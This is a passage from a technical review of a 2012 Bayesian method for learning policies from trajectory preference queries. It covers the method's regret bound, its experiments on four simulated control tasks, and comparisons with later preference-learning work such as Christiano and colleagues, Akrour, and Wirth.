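- **Environment:** there are S states, A actions and H steps per episode, all finite. The dynamics are unknown, with a Dirichlet prior, the standard prior over probabilities of discrete outcomes.
- **Reward:** the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights.
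- **Expert:** the answers follow a logistic curve. One number sets how decisive the expert is, and another how well the expert knows the true weights.

After K comparisons, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, the simple regret is at most

√[ 20 δ₂ S²AH³ ln(2KSA/δ₁) / (2K(1 + L) − L) ], where L = ln(SAH/δ₁).

The factor δ₂ accounts for an earlier dataset of N comparisons. With N fixed, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so halving the regret bound takes about four times as many comparisons. This is much slower than the exponential fall for query by committee.

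The constants are also large. Suppose a designer divides the car's positions and velocities into 100 states, with two actions, episodes of 100 steps, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. With δ₁ = 0.05 and no help from earlier data (δ₂ = 1), the bound guarantees a regret of at most 10 out of a possible 100 only after about 4.5 billion comparisons. The proof covers the algorithm with exact posteriors, while the experiments use the bootstrapped approximation.

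δ₂ falls exponentially with N, the number of stored comparisons, suggesting that earlier data help enormously. But the formula's only other inputs are the expert's reliability and a few properties of the rewards and features, so it ignores how often the data visit each state. If all the stored trajectories differed only in their first action, a million comparisons would reveal little about what to do later, yet the formula would put the regret close to zero. The paper says that poor coverage weakens the guarantee, so the bound should be read as applying to data that cover the states that matter.

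None of these three results covers a posterior over policies. Dueling Posterior Sampling and *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* keep a posterior over rewards, which makes it easy to express lost reward in terms of the learner's uncertainty. The algorithms of Xu, Wang and colleagues keep no posterior, and their analysis only assumes that preferences depend on hidden rewards. A similar proof for the 2012 method would have to show that policies whose clips stay close to the target's also earn nearly as much reward. This can be false in the bicycle task, where a difference of 0.02 radians in tilt can determine whether the bicycle falls.

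## The experiments on four simulated control tasks

No theorem covers the 2012 method, so the evidence for it comes from experiments that Wilson and colleagues ran on four standard reinforcement learning tasks. The learner had to swing a two-link robot called the acrobot up into a handstand, drive the underpowered car out of its valley, balance a pole on a moving cart, and keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps.

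### Tasks and settings

| Task | Policy weights | Clip length in steps | Start states for queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 (4 features, 3 actions) | 10 | Not reported |
| Mountain Car | 16 (8 features, 2 actions) | 10 | Not reported |
| Cart-Pole | 12 (4 features) | 10 in the text, 20 in a figure caption | Not reported |
| Bicycle Balancing | 100 (20 features, 5 actions) | 300 | Close to balanced |

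The acrobot's features are its two joint angles and their velocities, and its policy applies positive, negative or no torque at the hip. Wilson and colleagues took the bicycle simulator, features and actions from earlier papers.

Their description of Cart-Pole has gaps that anyone repeating the experiment would have to fill by guessing. With four features, 12 weights imply three actions, but they mention only positive and negative changes in the cart's velocity. They list the state as the cart's velocity, the change in that velocity, the pole's angle and its angular velocity. This omits the cart's position, although the reward penalizes the cart for moving away from the midpoint and the episode ends if the cart leaves its track. Either they mislabelled a variable, or the policy had to keep the cart near the middle without its position as an input.

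They would also have to guess the start states for three of the tasks, because Wilson and colleagues specify them only for the bicycle.

### How they measured learning

For each task, Wilson and colleagues hand-designed a near-optimal target policy. The synthetic expert compared the two clips in a query with the target policy's behaviour from the same start state, then sampled its answer from the response model. The learner used the same response model to interpret the answer.

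The measure of progress was the estimated expected return of the MAP policy from the learner's posterior samples, computed with a reward that the learner was never given. The acrobot loses reward in proportion to its foot's distance from the target position, and the car loses a fixed amount for every step it takes to reach the flag. The bicycle loses reward in proportion to its tilt, and a fixed amount for falling.

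They reasoned that if the posterior concentrates on the target's parameters, the return of the MAP policy will approach the target's return. But a high return doesn't show that the learner found the target, because a different policy may earn just as much. A more unusual target, such as a rider who weaves gently from side to side, would have made the test stricter. A learner that rode in a straight line would earn a higher return than that target without having learned what the expert wanted.

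Wilson and colleagues compared their two selection rules, Query by Disagreement (QBD) and Expected Belief Change (EBC), with a random baseline. The baseline draws a start state from the same distribution as the other rules, draws two policies from the prior, and shows the expert one clip of each. It does not use earlier answers to choose a query, but the learner uses every answer to update its posterior.

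The learning curves are averages over repeated runs, but the number of runs is 20 in the text and 50 in the figure caption. The standard error of each average would be about 1.6 times as large with 20 runs as with 50, which matters when the differences between rules are small.

### What they found

The learner performed well on all four tasks with all three ways of choosing queries. The advantage of active selection varied widely between tasks.

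The benefit of active query selection was largest for the car, where the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match its performance after 50 EBC queries. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, 50 answers take about three minutes and 500 take about half an hour. Active selection also helped a lot on Cart-Pole, but Wilson and colleagues give no comparable figure.

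On the acrobot, 25 random queries were enough for good performance, which left little room for improvement. On the bicycle, the three curves were hard to tell apart. EBC did slightly better than QBD on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation. Wilson and colleagues report no significance test for these small differences.

Wilson and colleagues attribute the results for the car and the pole to "plateaus" in the space of policies, large regions where different parameters produce almost the same behaviour. Two policies drawn from the prior often come from the same plateau, so their clips look alike. The researchers found that many of the random queries paired clips that were hard to distinguish, and that later queries tended to resemble earlier ones. The queries chosen by QBD and EBC were more varied.

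Such clips can look almost the same to a person. In a calculation with Gymnasium's constants, two cars whose policies push left and right at random for ten steps typically end up about 0.03 apart on a track 1.8 long.

But the synthetic expert also counts the actions. If the designer codes them as +1 and −1, and the target almost always chooses the same action in a given state, the two clips match the target's actions equally often in 18 percent of random pairs. In the other 82 percent, the actions differ enough for the expert to pick the closer clip at least about 98 percent of the time. Wilson and colleagues found that random clips were hard for the expert to tell apart, so they may have given actions less weight, or most policies from the prior may have kept pushing in the same direction. The figure of 500 queries therefore depends on settings that they did not report.

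The paper attributes the bicycle result to the start states and the long clips. From most positions, the bicycle goes into a spiral that no policy can stop, and the rider's actions then have little visible effect. To avoid such positions, every query started close to balance. From there, poor policies are easy to tell from better ones, and better ones are common enough that random queries often include them.

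Later work on the same simulator supports the clip-length part of this explanation. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, observed that their bicycle controllers tended either to fall within 300 steps or to stay up until the end of the ride. A 300-step clip may therefore show most of the difference between a good controller and a bad one, while a ten-step clip of the car shows only a small part of its climb.

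### A missing comparison

QBD differs from the random baseline by drawing its policies from the posterior instead of the prior and by rejecting pairs that behave too similarly. The experiments don't show which difference produced the gain. Wilson and colleagues could have found out by adding a fourth learner that draws two policies from the posterior and always asks about them.

An experiment by Christiano and colleagues suggests that the source of the clips may matter more than the rule for choosing among them. They tested two simpler versions of their learner. One picked pairs at random from the clips the agent was currently producing, and its results were mixed compared with active selection. The other collected all its comparisons at the start of training, before the agent had learned anything, and did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them,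 which led to extremely long rallies.

The 2012 baseline resembles the second of these versions, because its clips never reflect what the learner has learned. If the same pattern holds for a posterior over policies, much of the gain on the car and pole tasks came from showing the expert up-to-date policies, which QBD can do with little computation. EBC's small advantage over QBD fits this explanation. But the two systems are very different, and early clips may reveal less of the reward in Pong than on the 2012 tasks.

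### An expert who follows the learner's own model

The synthetic expert and the learner share the same assumptions. They use the same distance between trajectories, with the same units and noise scale. They probably also share a class of policies. The response model requires a target θ*, so the hand-designed target was presumably one setting of the learner's weights.

Such a test is still worth running because the learner relies on noisy gradients and simulated distances, and could have failed even with an ideal expert. Its success shows that the sampler can find a good policy from a modest number of answers when the assumptions are correct, but not what happens when they are wrong.

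Wilson and colleagues could have tested wrong assumptions with little extra work:

- **An expert who judges by reward.** They already had a reward function for each task, so a second program could have preferred the clip with more reward. This would have worked well for the bicycle, whose reward depends on its tilt at every step. It would have been useless for the car, because all ten-step clips that end before the flag earn the same total. On the acrobot, such an expert might reject a backswing that the robot needs in order to build up speed.
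- **An expert with a different noise scale.** Akrour and colleagues later ran this kind of test on their grid task, and found that the learner's assumption about the expert affected how many mistakes the expert made.
- **An expert with a different distance.** The program could have judged only the motion of the car, as an onlooker would, while the learner also counted the actions.

A wrong response model could also change the ranking of the selection rules. With random queries, the model affects only how the learner interprets the answers. EBC also uses the model to choose the queries, so it may keep choosing queries that seem informative only because the model is wrong. The tenfold saving on the car might shrink, or even disappear, with a person who judges clips differently than the model assumes.

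### Comparing the results with other methods

Wilson and colleagues compared their method only with versions of itself. Wirth and colleagues call the test of the two selection rules a "limited, comparative evaluation" and note in their 2017 survey that nobody had compared all the rules in the field.

Readers can't fill this gap by comparing results from different papers. According to the survey, the best methods typically needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on classic tasks like these. But researchers changed the noise, features or action limits, so results are usually not comparable even when the tasks have the same name.

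In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues compared their results with those from 2012 and concluded that their method did better. On Cart-Pole, their method needed two comparisons on average, against about 15 for the 2012 method. On the bicycle task, it needed 15, against about 20. The text of the 2012 paper gives neither of the older figures, so they presumably read them off the graphs. They do not report running the 2012 method themselves.

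Their expert also had to watch much more. For Cart-Pole, the expert ranked each new run of up to 3,000 steps against the best earlier one, so two comparisons involve three runs and as many as 9,000 steps. Fifteen queries with two ten-step clips each come to 300 steps, or 600 if the clips were 20 steps. Which method is less work depends on how quickly a person can judge a long run, which may take only a glance if the pole falls early in one run and stays up in the other.

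The setups can differ widely, as they do for the bicycle task. The third column of the table describes *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016), whose method learned to ride the bicycle without a simulator that could start from any state.

| | Wilson and colleagues | *Programming by Feedback* | *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* |
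|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert compares | 300-step clips | Runs of up to 30,000 steps | 50-step runs |
| Policy | Softmax with 100 weights | Neural network with 210 weights | Gaussian process |
| Actions | Five fixed choices | Continuous | Continuous |
| How the program answers | Distance to a target, with noise | Tilt over the run, with noise | Total reward, without noise |
| Comparisons | About 20, as Akrour and colleagues report | 15 | 26 allowed |

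Akrour and colleagues attribute their advantage on the bicycle to learning the value of trajectories, which they say required a fifth as many parameters as learning a policy. That may be right, but the longer runs or the different expert could also explain the advantage. They also object that Wilson and colleagues assume considerable knowledge of the task, because the designer must know which start states are interesting. The bicycle result supports this objection, since Wilson and colleagues say random queries did so well partly because of the choice of start states.

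### The criticism from 2017, and experiments with people

Christiano and colleagues, who borrowed the query format, made the best-known criticism of the 2012 experiments. They pointed out that the feedback came from the learner's own Bayesian model, and said it was unclear whether the method could handle complex tasks or real human feedback.

They wrongly write that the method produces trajectories using the MAP policy. Wilson and colleagues generate queries from policies sampled from the posterior and use the MAP policy only for evaluation. This mistake doesn't affect the criticism, and the survey by Wirth and colleagues supports the doubt about complex tasks. Wirth and colleagues note that methods that search directly over policy parameters usually work with fewer than about 100 of them. The bicycle policy, the largest in the 2012 experiments, is already at that limit.

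Christiano and colleagues ran their own method on much harder problems: eight simulated robot tasks, some with dozens of degrees of freedom, and seven Atari games. One of the robot tasks was a simple version of Cart-Pole, included to represent the difficulty of tasks in earlier work. People answered 700 queries for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

With 700 answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more reward, the learner did nearly as well on every robot task as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that could see the reward. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful. The games were harder. With a program answering, the learner nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 answers, but it never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. On the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training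 on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. They trained a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips by answering 900 queries in less than an hour. This resembles the situation that motivated the 2012 method, in which a person can recognise a movement but would struggle to demonstrate it.

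These experiments show that people can teach complex behaviour by comparing clips one or two seconds long, which answers one of the doubts about trajectory preference queries. They do not show that people's answers would work with the 2012 response model, because Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward function to the answers. Their contractors read a short description of the task and were not asked which clip was closer to a target policy.

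The human results also come from a single run per task, while the results with a program answering the queries average three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short. Small differences between the human and synthetic results could therefore be due to chance or to who answered.

The contractors' instructions may have made up for the lack of a common start state. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk on the state of the field, notes that the instructions told people to judge the actions in a clip and not the agent's situation, such as how many lives it had left. Wilson and colleagues separate the two by starting both clips in the same state.

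### Active and random queries since 2012

None of the later experiments described here reran the 2012 method, so there is no independent check on the tenfold saving for the car. Several researchers have compared active and random queries in other preference learners, with mixed results.

Clarke (2019) writes in a master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, that after Christiano and colleagues got mixed results, the researchers who continued their work on Atari in 2018 left out active selection.

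Clarke used Cart-Pole and a grid world to test possible explanations for the mixed results, including asking too many questions at once, poor estimates of the learner's uncertainty and a poor rule for choosing queries. Clarke concluded that the benefit of active selection depends on two properties of the task: how many preferences the learner needs for a good reward model, and how often the agent produces informative trajectories.

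These two properties fit the 2012 results well, even though Clarke studied learners that model a reward. The acrobot needed few answers under any rule, so a better choice of queries could save little. The start states and long clips made informative pairs common for the bicycle. They were rare for the car, where the choice of queries mattered most. This suggests that a designer could predict the benefit of choosing queries carefully by drawing random pairs and checking how often the two clips look different.

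*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* goes further and concludes that complex directed exploration "might be unnecessary". Its learner explores by acting partly at random, and controls how quickly this randomness declines. In 15 rounds on the paper's version of the acrobot task, the learner reached a median score of −211, compared with −385 for an earlier method. But this is weak evidence against active queries. The learner still selects the runs it predicts the expert will like best, and the researchers did not test the same learner with a rule like QBD or EBC. They also made sure every acrobot trial produced a preference within the first three rounds, because a random policy rarely reaches the goal and two failed runs give the expert nothing to compare.

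In the 2024 talk, Akrour argues that choosing queries by disagreement explores too much, since the learner doesn't need an equally accurate reward model everywhere. Akrour cites 2024 work by Hu and colleagues, in which picking queries at random from the agent's most recent trajectories did better than the methods they compared it with. This again suggests that clips from the current policy are useful even when chosen at random. Akrour also asks whether people would find such clips hard to rank, since they come from similar policies and differ mainly by chance.

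The number of answers still matters a lot in practice. Akrour estimates that current methods with deep neural networks need at least 500 answers, which is probably too many for one farmer who wants advice on when to water and fertilize a crop. Christiano and colleagues were less concerned. They calculated that 5,000 answers would take about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computation for an Atari game cost about $25. But their answers came from several contractors, and a system that has to learn one person's preferences can't divide the work that way.

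Evidence from real people is scarcer, because most researchers still use simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues compared active and random queries only with a program answering them. Bıyık and colleagues compared two active rules in their user study, but had no random group. In the 2026 user study of *CRED*, participants answered both active and random queries. The active method did better, though not significantly on the table task. But *CRED* also chose the environment for each comparison, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better pairs of clips.
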